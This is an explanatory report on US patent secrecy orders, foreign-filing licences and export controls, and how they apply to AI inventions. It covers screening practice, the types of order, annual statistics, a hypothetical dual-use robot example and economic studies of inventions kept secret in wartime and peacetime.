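# Patent Secrecy Orders, Foreign-Filing Licences and Export Controls on AI Inventions

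## What a patent application reveals and how a government can intervene

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor describes the invention publicly. Governments have long made exceptions to this disclosure requirement. When officials judge that a description would help an enemy, they can withhold it from publication and forbid the inventor to disclose it. They can also require inventors to get permission before applying abroad, control exports of the technology, or refuse patents for a whole class of inventions. The United States issued its first secrecy orders in the First World War and revived them in the Second. Congress then extended them to peacetime with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, as Nestor recounts in the law-review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*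 (2026). Patent applications on artificial intelligence go through the same system.

### The patent bargain

Lawyers call the exchange the patent bargain. According to the National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026), inventors often have a motive to keep the details of an invention secret, and they get the right to exclude others in return for disclosing them. The law firm Orrick says the right generally lasts twenty years. It applies even against a competitor who develops the same invention independently, which Hiler and Pilcher's *Patent-versus-trade-secret decision hinges on key factors* identifies as the critical difference from trade secret law.

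The section of the U.S. Code headed *Specification* requires an inventor to describe the invention in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", so that any person skilled in the field can make and use it. This is the enablement requirement. *The Enablement Requirement*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners, traces the test to a 1916 Supreme Court decision. A description fails the test if a skilled reader would still need "undue" experimentation. Courts decide this by weighing eight factors, including how predictable the field is, how much direction the inventor gives and whether there are working examples.

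To meet the disclosure duty, an applicant need not describe a perfected commercial version, should preferably leave out what the field already knows, and usually needs to describe only one working method. But a broad claim needs a broad description. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down Amgen's claims to an entire class of antibodies defined by their function. Amgen had given the amino acid sequences of 26 of them, and the evidence was that the class included millions.

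The applicant also does not need to have built the invention. In a 1987 case about the light amplifier, the forerunner of the laser, nobody had made one when the applicant, Gould, filed, and the court held that this alone did not justify refusing a patent. An application can therefore contain usable instructions for a technology before it exists anywhere, which is presumably when a defence ministry would most want to read them.

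### From filing to grant

Suppose a company files its first US application on 1 March 2027, for a new way of training a neural network. Almost nobody sees it at this stage. According to the USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, patent office staff must keep pending applications confidential and risk dismissal and criminal penalties if they do not.

Under the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty, the company has until 1 March 2028, twelve months after its first application, to apply in other member countries. Their patent offices must treat the later applications as if they had arrived on the same day as the first, a rule called the right of priority. Nothing that happens in between, such as publication of the invention, can hurt the later applications, according to the *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)* from the World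 Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The company could present its method at a conference in April 2027 and still file in Germany or Japan the following February.

The office then publishes the application promptly after 1 September 2028. The law sets the delay at 18 months from the earliest filing date on which the applicant relies, whether or not an examiner has reached a decision. From the day of publication, anyone can read the description. Meanwhile, the examiner checks whether the invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person and whether the description is adequate. If the application passes, the office grants the patent and opens the file to the public if it has not already published the application.

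Those cases exist because an American applicant can opt out of the 18-month publication by giving up most foreign protection. According to the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the applicant must certify on the day of filing that the invention has not been, and will not be, the subject of an application in any country that publishes at 18 months. An applicant who is undecided about filing in such a country cannot certify this. An applicant who later files abroad must tell the office within 45 days, or the office treats the US application as abandoned.

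A government's options depend on when it acts in the patent timetable. If officials block foreign filing past month 12, the inventor loses the priority date abroad and may lose the foreign patents too. If they act only after month 18, the description is already online. US regulations therefore delay publication while defence agencies are still reviewing an application, until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later. This delay applies only to publication by the patent office and does not by itself stop the applicant from disclosing the invention.

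### What an AI application contains

The term "AI patent" covers many technologies. The USPTO identifies such patents with a trained classifier that has eight categories, which *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) lists as machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and AI hardware. By that measure, the office granted 595,047 AI patents between 1990 and 2019. AI patenting has grown since. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that the annual count of worldwide AI grants by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS passed 100,000 for the first time. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) reports WIPO's finding that the number of newly published generative AI patent families (a family is the set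 of applications, in various countries, on one invention) rose more in 2024 and 2025 together than in the preceding decade.

A typical application on a machine-learning technique describes the architecture (the parts of the network and how data flow between them), how to prepare the data, and the training method, often with equations and a flow chart. It also names some uses, such as translating text or reading medical scans. Applicants must explain how the program achieves the result they claim. In guidance published in the Federal Register (2019), the USPTO reminded examiners that software claims defined by their function need a proper supporting description, like any other claims.

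A patent application usually leaves out the finished product. It rarely includes the model weights (the numbers that a network learns in training and that determine how it behaves), the training data or the full code. The enablement rules allow this because a skilled reader who has the method can train a network and obtain their own weights. That may take a great deal of work, but under the USPTO's manual complex experimentation is acceptable if people in the field typically do it, and people in this field typically train networks. On data, even a disclosure proposal that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) sent to WIPO went no further than aggregate statistics about a dataset. Applicants who want to submit code can file it as a separate appendix, which is not part of the printed patent (BlueIron IP, *MPEP § 608.05(a)*).

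Some omissions are deliberate. Orrick's *To Patent or Not to Patent* (2018) describes a Texas dispute in which EMC accused Pike of misappropriating its trade secrets. Pike answered that the information was in an EMC patent application and so could not be secret. EMC replied that it had "purposely excluded certain information" from the application, and the appeal court sided with EMC. But an applicant who admits to holding something back may give an opponent grounds for attacking the patent. US law also requires an application to describe the best way the inventor knows of carrying out the invention, though since 2011 failure to do so has no longer been a reason to invalidate a patent.

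A rival can learn nearly everything they need from an AI patent application if the hard part of the invention was the idea and a competent team could implement it in a week. But if the hard part was assembling the data and paying for the computing power, a rival who reads the application still has most of the work to do.

### Why officials worry

*Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026), a guest opinion piece published in August 2026 on the patent-law news site IPWatchdog, has a title meant to alarm, but it clearly sets out a concern that officials share. Keller argues that for two centuries the readers of patents were mainly competitors and researchers, but that now "the audience has changed". Studying a rival's patents used to take a team of engineers and lawyers, who read the filings of a few companies by hand. AI tools can process millions of documents through free interfaces that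 the patent offices provide, and can match them against scientific papers, government grants and job advertisements.

Published patent applications reveal more than inventions. A series of filings shows where a company is investing, often years before a product appears. The background section, where the applicant explains what was wrong with earlier methods, points to problems the company has not solved. The inventors' names show who the experts are, and recruiters have used them to poach engineers.

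If Keller is right, the problem lies in the pattern across filings, but secrecy orders apply to single inventions. A screener who finds each of a company's forty filings harmless has no obvious ground for withholding what they reveal together.

Governments worry about AI leaking abroad by any route. The European Commission has named AI as one of four technologies with the most immediate and sensitive risks of leakage, according to a briefing paper from the CITP, a British research centre on trade policy. Chatterji and Murray (2025), two economists of innovation, document a wider shift among governments from encouraging critical technologies to spread towards trying to control them.

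### Four points of intervention

A government that wants to act on this worry has four main legal instruments:

- A secrecy order withholds the patent and forbids disclosure of the invention in any form, and it binds the inventor, the owner of the application and anyone else who knows of the invention.
- A foreign-filing licence is permission that an inventor needs before filing a patent application in another country, and the requirement binds people who make an invention on the country's territory or, under some national laws, who live there.
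- An export control restricts the transfer of the underlying technology to foreigners, and it binds whoever holds that technology, including people who have never applied for a patent.
- A categorical bar makes a whole class of inventions unpatentable, and it binds the patent office, which must refuse the application however good the invention is.

Unlike the other interventions, a categorical bar on patents in a field does not by itself prevent disclosure. An inventor in that field loses the patent that would have rewarded disclosure but can still publish, unless another law forbids it.

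All four face the same difficulty because many technologies are dual-use, with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Nestor quotes a British brigadier general who asked, after the Treaty of Versailles, how anyone could tell war explosives from commercial ones, when the dynamite that blasts a quarry works just as well for army engineers. Mathematics can be dual-use too. Scientists looking for a way to detect nuclear tests rediscovered the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm central to modern signal processing. For AI, Mondaq's *Patents Under Lock and Key* contrasts medical diagnosis with surveillance and autonomous weapons. A patent application for a better image classifier may mention only diagnosis, even though the same method will also work for surveillance or weapons.

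### Trade secrecy and open publication

Inventors do not have to apply for patents, and the reach of every power in the list depends on what they do instead.

A company can instead keep its invention as a trade secret. Orrick points out that a trade secret can last indefinitely, but the owner loses it if someone else develops the same thing, reverse-engineers the product or leaks the secret. Secrecy is therefore a good choice for a training technique that never leaves the company's own servers, but a poor one for a machine on open sale. Volpe Koenig's *Choosing Trade Secrets Over Patents* suggests that an AI company might combine the two approaches by patenting its user interface and keeping its model architecture and training datasets secret. The patent office would then see only the part that interests security officials least.

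Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *The NatSec100 and the Patent Paradox*, by the law firm Fish & Richardson, examined a 2026 cohort of national-security start-ups and found that the ten largest portfolios held about two thirds of all the patent families. Those ten companies are concentrated in fields such as space hardware and advanced materials, where a rival can examine the finished product. Other companies had no patents on the public record, and the firm notes that software-heavy companies and those doing classified work often rely on speed and secrecy. The law also encourages secrecy. NSCAI (2021), a US government commission on AI and national security, complained that American courts had made software patents so uncertain since 2010 that inventors were turning to trade secrets, which add nothing to public knowledge.

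When an owner keeps an invention as a trade secret, the patent office has no application to screen. Secrecy orders and foreign-filing licences both start from an application, so neither applies. Of the four instruments, only the export control still applies, and officials may not know that the invention exists.

The other alternative is to publish. Once a paper or code release has disclosed the invention, nobody can patent it as new except the inventor, in countries that allow a grace period. The United States allows a year, and Nestor argues that a reform which took effect in 2013 widened the exceptions, especially for disclosures made abroad, and so weakened secrecy orders. Under these rules an inventor can publish in January, apply in October, and then receive a secrecy order for an invention that has been public for nine months. The regulations partly account for this. The USPTO's *Secrecy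 Orders* explains how an inventor can petition to have an order lifted because the facts make it "ineffectual or futile", and an earlier publication is the kind of fact this covers.

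## How a US secrecy order works and how often it is used

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is now the U.S. Code chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. Section 181 authorises secrecy orders, section 182 lets the USPTO treat an invention as abandoned if the inventor disobeys an order, and section 186 makes disobedience a crime. The Commissioner for Patents, who heads the patent side of the USPTO, issues every order but does not decide whether one is needed, and must issue one when a defence agency asks.

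### Two legal tests

The process for imposing a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, for example because its own scientists did the work, the agency concerned decides alone. The head of the agency needs only to believe that publication "might" be detrimental to national security.

Private inventors are in a somewhat stronger position. The Commissioner first considers whether publication "might" be detrimental and, if so, must let the defence agencies inspect the application. These are the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy (which took over the role from the Atomic Energy Commission) and any other agency the President designates, such as Homeland Security in 2003. Each official who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgement for the file. An order follows only if an agency concludes that publication "would"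 be detrimental.

It is hard to say how much protection the word "would" gives, because both tests rest on an official's opinion and section 181 defines neither "detrimental" nor "national security". In 2012 the USPTO asked for comments on whether to also withhold patents whose publication would damage the country's economic security, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a document index from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has collected records on the system for years. Section 181 still covers only national security.

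Under the USPTO's rules, defence agencies do not see applications for inventions made outside the United States. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark* (1991) reports that the office at the time assumed an invention was foreign only if all its inventors were, so one American inventor made a referral possible. Nuclear inventions went to the Department of Energy wherever they came from. If the same practice holds today, defence agencies would not see a US application for a machine-learning method devised by four Canadians in Toronto.

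### Two minutes per application

The best recent evidence on who does the screening comes from a labour dispute. In August 2025 President Trump removed the USPTO's patent staff from the federal collective bargaining system. The law allows this for bodies whose primary functions include national security work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Exempts Agencies with National Security Missions* (2025) gave the Invention Secrecy Act as the reason. The examiners' union sued, arguing that secrecy work was a tiny part of the office's business.

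According to the union's motion, as reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners screen applications for referral to defence agencies. They do this as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year. Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner for Patents, declared that the work occupies "only a few dozen" of about 10,000 employees.

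The union had an obvious interest in making the job look small, but the numbers are at least consistent with one another. Two minutes for each of 600,000 applications comes to 20,000 hours a year, or 800 hours for each of the 25 screeners, which is a little under half of a full-time job. The motion's estimate of about 50 applications a year ending up under secrecy orders was roughly right for 2020 and 2021 but far too low for 2024. The motion also said that the office "does not assess" whether releasing an application could harm national security. Section 181 requires the Commissioner to form a view on that, although in practice this amounts to a quick decision on whether to pass the application to someone else.

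In 1991 the responsible group was larger, with about 60 professionals (some 50 of them examiners with security clearances) and 30 support staff. It also examined the secret applications for patentability, so its size is only roughly comparable to today's 25 screeners. Ordinary examiners provide a second check. BlueIron IP's *What is the role of patent examiners in identifying sensitive subject matter* quotes the USPTO manual's instruction that all examiners watch for "obviously sensitive" material, including anything an applicant adds later by amendment.

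The USPTO sends only a small share of applications to the agencies for review. *Secret Patents*, an old, undated post by Michael Ravnitzky, put the share at about three per cent. That would be 18,000 applications a year at today's volume, though the share may well have changed. USPTO.report's *Patent FAQ*, which reproduces the office's answers to applicants, says the agencies try to finish within six months but often take longer because they receive so many cases. The USPTO has "very limited authority" to end a review.

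### The security category list and AI

Screeners compare each application with the Patent Security Category Review List, which the military supplies. The public can read one edition, from January 1971, which divides technology into 21 groups over 24 pages. Some entries are predictable, such as chemical warfare agents. Others are more surprising, such as the inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare that Nestor mentions. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) found that solar generators qualified for review if they were more than 20 per cent efficient, a level that ordinary rooftop panels now reach.

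The list has tended to change more slowly than technology. In 1991 the office was still using the 1971 edition, with five pages of revisions. That edition shows the categories and often the technical thresholds. A new edition appeared in May 2009, but the government blacked out almost all of the text before releasing it, so readers can learn little from it except that the list had been updated.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the list includes AI, because the 1971 edition is too old to settle the matter and redactions hide anything officials wrote about it in 2009. The answer may matter less than it seems, because an AI application can match a category that does not mention AI. One 1971 entry covers any "weapons system using any component or components" that would bring about a "unique result", and a neural network that steers a missile would fit that description.

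According to the USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), screeners supplemented the security category list with the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies and two export control lists, one for weapons and one for other sensitive goods. Export control lists are public, so an AI company that finds its technology on one has a hint, though only a hint, that a screener might stop its application.

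The number of current secrecy orders on AI inventions could be anywhere from zero to several hundred. The official statistics sort orders by sponsoring agency and type, not by technology. The counts of AI patents in the previous section do not help either, because they cover only granted patents and so exclude any the office has withheld.

Because the list is secret, inventors may not know that their work could draw a secrecy order. Nestor points out that the standard application form has a box to tick for secrecy orders and refers the applicant to a regulation, which does not explain what kind of invention might be a threat. The maker of an inflatable raft in the 1970s, for example, would have had no warning. One argument for keeping the list secret is that it would show a foreign military which technologies the American military values most.

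### What the order forbids

If an agency asks for an order, the office writes separately to each inventor and to their attorney. From that date they may not disclose the invention to anyone who did not already know of it, including the company's own employees, unless the order permits it. The order also covers any other application, earlier or later, that contains a significant part of the same material.

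Under the USPTO's manual, an inventor who has told an American citizen in the United States about the invention must promptly inform that person of the secrecy order and the penalties for violating it. If the inventor has told someone abroad, or a foreign national in the United States, the inventor must not mention the order to that person. The inventor must instead give the patent office the person's name and address, the date, and what the person learned. The rule presumably exists because telling a foreigner about the order would reveal which invention the United States considers sensitive.

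According to the USPTO's *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings*, staff then delete the application from the office's image systems and convert it to paper. They keep the files in a locked vault, and applicants must send their letters by post or deliver them by hand.

### Three types of order

The severity of an order depends on its type. The USPTO has three, and the differences between them are large.

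A type 1 order covers unclassified technology that cannot lawfully be exported without government approval. Only the Department of Defense requests these orders. The owner may still use and disclose the invention for what the USPTO's 1991 description calls "legitimate business purposes", which include professional scientific research, manufacture and sale in the United States, and sale abroad under an export licence. The owner must tell everyone involved about the order. Since the owner already had to obey export law, the order's main effect is that the owner cannot get a patent or publish the invention while it lasts. The owner may apply for patents in 18 allied countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not directly at the European Patent Office, which has no security agreement with the United States.

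A type 2 order covers classified or classifiable information held by a company that has a security agreement with the Department of Defense, as most defence contractors do. The company treats the application like any other secret document and may discuss it with people who hold the right clearance. In the early years of these orders, patent attorneys often lacked clearance or a suitable safe. The orders also gave a level of secrecy without identifying the sensitive passages, so the holder had to treat every page as classified.

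A type 3 order covers equally sensitive information when the owner has no such agreement. It is also used when an agency outside the Department of Defense requests the order. It forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent. Many type 3 orders come with a standard document called Permit A, which partly relaxes the ban.

The strictest of these orders can therefore fall on the inventor with the least connection to the government. If a defence contractor and a lone engineer filed identical applications, the contractor would get a type 2 order and could still discuss the invention with colleagues who have clearance. The engineer would get a type 3 order and would need a permit to explain the invention to a new business partner. The stricter order has some logic because the engineer has no secure storage and nobody has vetted the partner, but the engineer never agreed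 to keep military secrets.

### Examination without a patent

The USPTO still examines an application under a secrecy order, following the procedure in its *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*. Examiners with security clearances work in a secure location and apply the same tests of novelty and obviousness as in other cases. If the examiner rejects the application, the applicant must reply as usual or lose it. An applicant who appeals must also complete the paperwork, although the appeal board will not normally hear the appeal until the order ends.

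If the application passes, the examiner sends a notice of allowability, which closes the examination, and the case then waits until the order ends.

The office can examine an application under a secrecy order because an examiner with clearance can judge the invention in private, and only the grant requires publication. If the order ends, the office can move to a grant without starting the examination again. In the meantime, the inventor learns from the notice that the order is the only obstacle to a patent, and from that point may claim compensation under section 183.

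As an exception, if the agency shows that examination itself might endanger the national interest, the Commissioner seals the application and nobody examines it.

### Renewal, petitions and penalties

An order lasts at most a year, but the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency declares that the national interest still requires secrecy. An order can be renewed any number of times. Orders in force during a war continue until a year after the fighting ends, and those in force during a national emergency continue until six months after it ends.

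A petition to lift an order must give reasons and identify any government contract behind the invention. An applicant can also ask for less than full removal, such as permission to show the invention to a named person. According to the USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), the office forwards all such petitions for a decision to the defence agency that wanted the order. If the agency refuses, the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, the cabinet member responsible for the patent office.

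Few people petition to have an order lifted or changed. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year for removal, twenty for permission to disclose or some other change, and one for a general permit. It allows an hour of a junior employee's time for each, at a total cost of about $1,100 a year. More than 6,000 orders are in force, so each year there is less than one removal petition per thousand orders. Nestor thinks such petitions are unlikely to succeed because applicants may not know what caught the agency's attention. That concern is reasonable, though the USPTO's manual advises applicants to contact the agency and ask which parts are sensitive. Petitions are probably also rare because most orders cover inventions by government employees and contractors, who have little reason to fight their employer or main customer.

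If an inventor breaches a secrecy order, section 182 allows the patent office to declare the invention abandoned from the moment of the breach. The inventor then forfeits every claim against the government based on the invention. Section 186 also makes it a crime for anyone who knows of the order to wilfully disclose the invention without permission, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

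### The numbers

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the annual totals released by the USPTO. The table combines them with the federation's earlier reports for 2017 and 2018. The US fiscal year ends on 30 September. The last column shows John Doe orders, which the government imposes on private inventors when it has no property interest in their work.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New | Rescinded | John Doe |
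|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The sources for the 2025 row are weaker than those for the other rows. The web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since its original date, gives the total and the numbers of new and rescinded orders. *Your patent sucks*, a video on secrecy orders, gives the same total and the 18 John Doe orders. The figures are consistent, since the previous total of 6,471 plus 102 new orders minus 30 rescinded orders is 6,543.

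The number of secrecy orders in force was 5,081 in 2009 (Federation of American Scientists, 2009) and had grown by 27 per cent by 2024, mainly because old orders rarely end. In 2024 the government lifted 40 of the 6,155 orders in force at the start of the year, and in 2021 it lifted none. Inventions released from an order do not always receive a patent. When the federation asked whether any of those released in 2018 had received one, the USPTO replied that it had no record of any.

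New orders nearly tripled in 2024, from 125 to 356. The Navy asked for 168 (up from 55), the Air Force for 113 (up from 43), and the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that deals with technology exports, for 46 (up from 2). The figures come with no explanation. Type 2 orders, the kind for defence contractors, rose from 8 to 94, which suggests that much of the growth came from military research programmes rather than a new interest in private inventors. If the secondary figures are right, new orders fell back to about their earlier level the next year.

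Even in 2024, new orders were rare, at about one for every 1,700 of the roughly 600,000 applications filed each year. Orders on private inventors are much rarer. The 25 John Doe orders of 2023 amount to one for every 24,000 applications.

The John Doe column deserves less trust than the others. Its counts are 29, 1, 25 and 0, and it is hard to see how private inventors could have caused such swings. In 2024 the office issued 102 type 3 orders on behalf of the Department of Defense. Its 1991 description reserves type 3 for inventions with no known government interest, which contradicts a John Doe count of zero. The current manual instead defines type 3 by the lack of a security agreement, so the 102 may include, for example, university inventions made with government money. The office may also have recorded these cases differently from year to year.

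In 2020 there were 21 John Doe orders, the kind imposed on private inventors, but only 11 orders of all types other than type 1. At least ten of the John Doe orders must therefore have been type 1, the mildest, which let the inventors carry on with their business.

### An example: targeting software for a warehouse robot

A hypothetical start-up in Pittsburgh has twelve employees and no government funding. It has developed an AI method that lets a machine with a camera pick out one moving object in a crowded scene, predict where the object will be half a second later and steer towards it. The company wants to sell robot arms that lift parcels off conveyor belts. On 7 June 2027 it files a patent application that describes the parcel robot in detail. On the last page, the company adds that the same method would let a drone find and strike a vehicle without a human operator.

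On the day of filing, secrecy law does not restrict what the company may say. The company can talk to customers and investors or publish a paper, as long as it complies with export controls.

A screener then spends about two minutes on the application, sees the drone on the last page, and sends the application to the Department of Defense. Had the company described only parcels, the text would not obviously have matched a weapons category, and the application would probably have gone straight to an ordinary examiner.

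The company can still speak publicly during the review, and in August its chief engineer presents the parcel robot at a conference. The talk covers the general approach but leaves out the clever part, the prediction step.

If the guidelines that the military adopted in 1986 still apply, a Pentagon reviewer first asks whether the government would classify the information if the government owned it. If so, the company gets a type 3 order, because it has no security agreement. If not, the reviewer asks whether export law controls the technology. If it does, the company gets a type 1 order. Otherwise, there is no order, and the application appears online in December 2028, 18 months after filing.

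Under a type 1 order, the company can go ahead with its plans largely unchanged. It can hire engineers, sell robots to American warehouses and look for foreign customers, provided it tells them about the order and gets any export licence it needs. It can also apply for patents in Germany and Japan through the agency that asked for the order, but it cannot publish the prediction step.

A type 3 order would be far worse. The twelve employees who already know the method could keep working on it, but they would need a permit to explain it to another employee. The company could not tell potential investors how the robot works. Selling the robot would also be risky if a buyer could work out the method by taking the software apart. The company would also have to review its past conversations. If an American investor saw the method in May, the company would have to warn that investor about the order.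 If a Japanese investor saw it at the same meeting, the company would have to report that investor's name to the patent office without telling the investor about the order.

The company can petition by arguing that the conference talk has already made the invention public. That argument works for the general approach, but the order also covers unpublished details, including the prediction step.

The company may do better to remove the last page. Under the USPTO's manual, an order can end if the applicant deletes the sensitive material and a skilled reader could still build the invention from what remains. If the Pentagon is worried only about the drone passage, deleting it solves the problem, since nobody needs that passage to build a parcel robot. But if the Pentagon is worried about the prediction step itself, the company cannot delete it, because the robot does not work without it. The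 same difficulty would arise with many dual-use AI methods, since the part with military value is often the part that makes the civilian product work.

If the company fails to get the order lifted, an examiner with security clearance continues to work on the application and may find in 2029 that it deserves a patent. The office then notifies the company of this finding but does not grant the patent. After that, the company hears from the office once a year, when the order comes up for renewal.

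The outcome might have been different if the Air Force had paid for the research and held rights in the invention. No screener would have looked at the application, and the Air Force would have needed to conclude only that publication might harm national security, rather than that it would.

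## What happened to inventions that were kept secret

Outsiders cannot study inventions that are still under secrecy orders. But thousands of older orders have ended, and economists have compared the inventions they covered with similar ones that were never secret. The largest group of these formerly secret inventions dates from the Second World War.

### From 1917 to 1951

In October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress first let the Commissioner of Patents keep inventions secret, but only for wartime. It renewed the power on 1 July 1940, just after the fall of France. Inventors could still put an invention beyond the reach of a secrecy order by applying abroad first. In August 1941 Congress banned foreign filing without permission and added the maximum fine and prison term that still apply today.

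Gross (2022) reports in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that examiners forwarded any application that seemed to concern national defence to reviewers from four agencies, including the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main source of wartime research contracts. A single recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. Orders had no end date, and inventors could not appeal them. One reviewer reported asking whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information.

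By mid-June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, about one for every 25 applications, compared with one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The share was much higher in some fields. Among applications that later became patents, orders covered 71 per cent of those on cryptography in the peak year, 62 per cent on synthetic rubber and 61 per cent on radar.

On 30 August 1945 a new commissioner, Casper Ooms, cancelled the orders all at once, effective 30 November. The agencies had 90 days to name exceptions, and fewer than 800 orders were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. At the meeting that led to this decision, officials worried that a permanent peacetime system would lead inventors to hide their work. Under the wartime system, National Cash Register had already risked losing patent rights in Britain because a US order stopped it from pursuing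 its application there. Congress made the system permanent anyway in the 1951 Act, but added the yearly renewals and the right of appeal.

### The mass release as an experiment

Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because officials picked out the important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations each than other patents of the same class and year, when the average patent received 4.6. A citation here is a reference in a later patent to an earlier, closely related one. Patent examiners supplied nearly all citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were technically close, not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

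Gross avoided the problem by using the mass release, when most orders ended together. An order on an application from 1940 could last five years, while one on an application from 1945 lasted only months, so the filing date serves as a measure of how long an invention stayed secret. Orders delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years and those filed in 1943 by about ten months, but did not clearly delay those filed in 1945. If secrecy does harm, secret patents should trail other patents filed in the same year by more in 1940 than in 1945.

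The data cover nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. Using the archives of three wartime agencies, Gross identified 8,475 applications under secrecy orders, about three quarters of all such applications. By 1979, 6,353 of them had become patents. Gross also found 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy and cleared. These are a good second comparison group because they looked sensitive enough to review but stayed public. Gross left out the atomic bomb project's patents because the mass release did not apply to them.

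### Lost business

To study firms, Gross calculated what share of each patent owner's wartime applications in each field received secrecy orders, then compared the owner's patenting in that field before and after the war. The estimates imply that an owner with every application in a field under an order was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than one with hardly any. The gap was still 25 points in the late 1950s. For owners with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, it was 67 points in 1946–50. Gross found no clear effect on large owners or on OSRD contractors.

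These owners may have stopped inventing in the field or kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because small firms reacted most, and other research suggests that large firms are more likely to switch to trade secrecy. This argument is indirect, and Gross accepts that patent data cannot settle the matter. The effect also outlasted the orders by 15 years, which is odd. Perhaps firms that had moved their research elsewhere found it too expensive to move back, or perhaps the 1951 Act maintained the threat of new orders.

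Evidence on sales comes from one company, Du Pont, which was then the largest American chemical manufacturer and received the most secrecy orders. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in five editions of Du Pont's product catalogue. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Secrecy seems to have kept some products off the market for a few years. Customers may not have lost much, since other companies could have been selling substitutes.

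### Lost follow-on inventions

Gross found no effect of longer secrecy on later citations across all patents, only among those whose owners had no OSRD contract. These owners' secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than similar patents that reviewers had cleared. Their secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited, as expected of important inventions that had hardly been secret. The two estimates differ by about 13 points, against a base citation rate of 86 per cent.

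Secrecy had its largest effect on whether a patent received even one or two citations, and Gross could not detect an effect at higher citation counts. Long secrecy therefore mostly affected modest inventions that might have led to one or two improvements, rather than major ones. The loss, which Gross calls a missing generation of follow-on invention, was also temporary. Patents with shorter secrecy drew more citations from inventions filed three or four years later, and then the difference faded.

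American patents began to list citations only in February 1947, so citation data miss the earliest follow-on work. As a check, Gross tracked words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Among owners without OSRD contracts, new words from secret patents filed in 1940 caught on less than other new words. There was no such gap for secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944. This pattern matches the one in the citations, but fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents.

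### Whether secrecy kept ideas from others

Gross tested whether the orders worked by counting how often the same words appeared each year in the text of non-secret patents and in the millions of volumes scanned by Google Books. These words, which include "radar" and "penicillin", had first entered patent titles in secret applications. Until 1945, their use followed the same trend as that of new words from ordinary patents. It jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. Words from applications that reviewers had cleared showed no such jump.

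Gross concludes that the policy was "relatively effective" at keeping technology out of public view. That is a reasonable conclusion, but the orders were only one part of wartime security. The government also classified its own research, and the word counts cannot separate the effects of the two. The counts also cover only printed text, so they would not show whether a spy had reported an invention or a German laboratory had independently developed the same device.

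### Orders from 1982 to 2000

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studies peacetime secrecy orders under the 1951 Act. It identifies the inventions using a public USPTO database that records letters between examiners and applicants. For patents filed from 1982 onwards, these include the letters that imposed, renewed and lifted secrecy orders. The sample has 2,542 formerly secret patents filed up to 2000, or 2,121 excluding those with foreign owners.

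A secret patent cannot be cited while it is secret, so the economists instead counted citations to the older, public patents that the secret ones had built on. For example, a public 1980 patent on a radar antenna might lead to an improvement in 1986 that is placed under a secrecy order. Other engineers can still build on the 1980 patent, but without the improvement. If the improvement would have helped them, the 1980 patent should receive fewer citations after 1986 than a similar patent whose improvement was published.

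De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched similar patents in two rounds. They first paired each secret patent with ordinary patents of the same class and year whose examiners had also worked on secret cases. They then paired the older patents that each group built on, matching them by class, year, American or foreign ownership, and the exact number of citations received before the secrecy order. The main analysis uses only orders that lasted more than three years, which leaves 505 older patents that secret inventions built on and 1,244 that ordinary ones built on.

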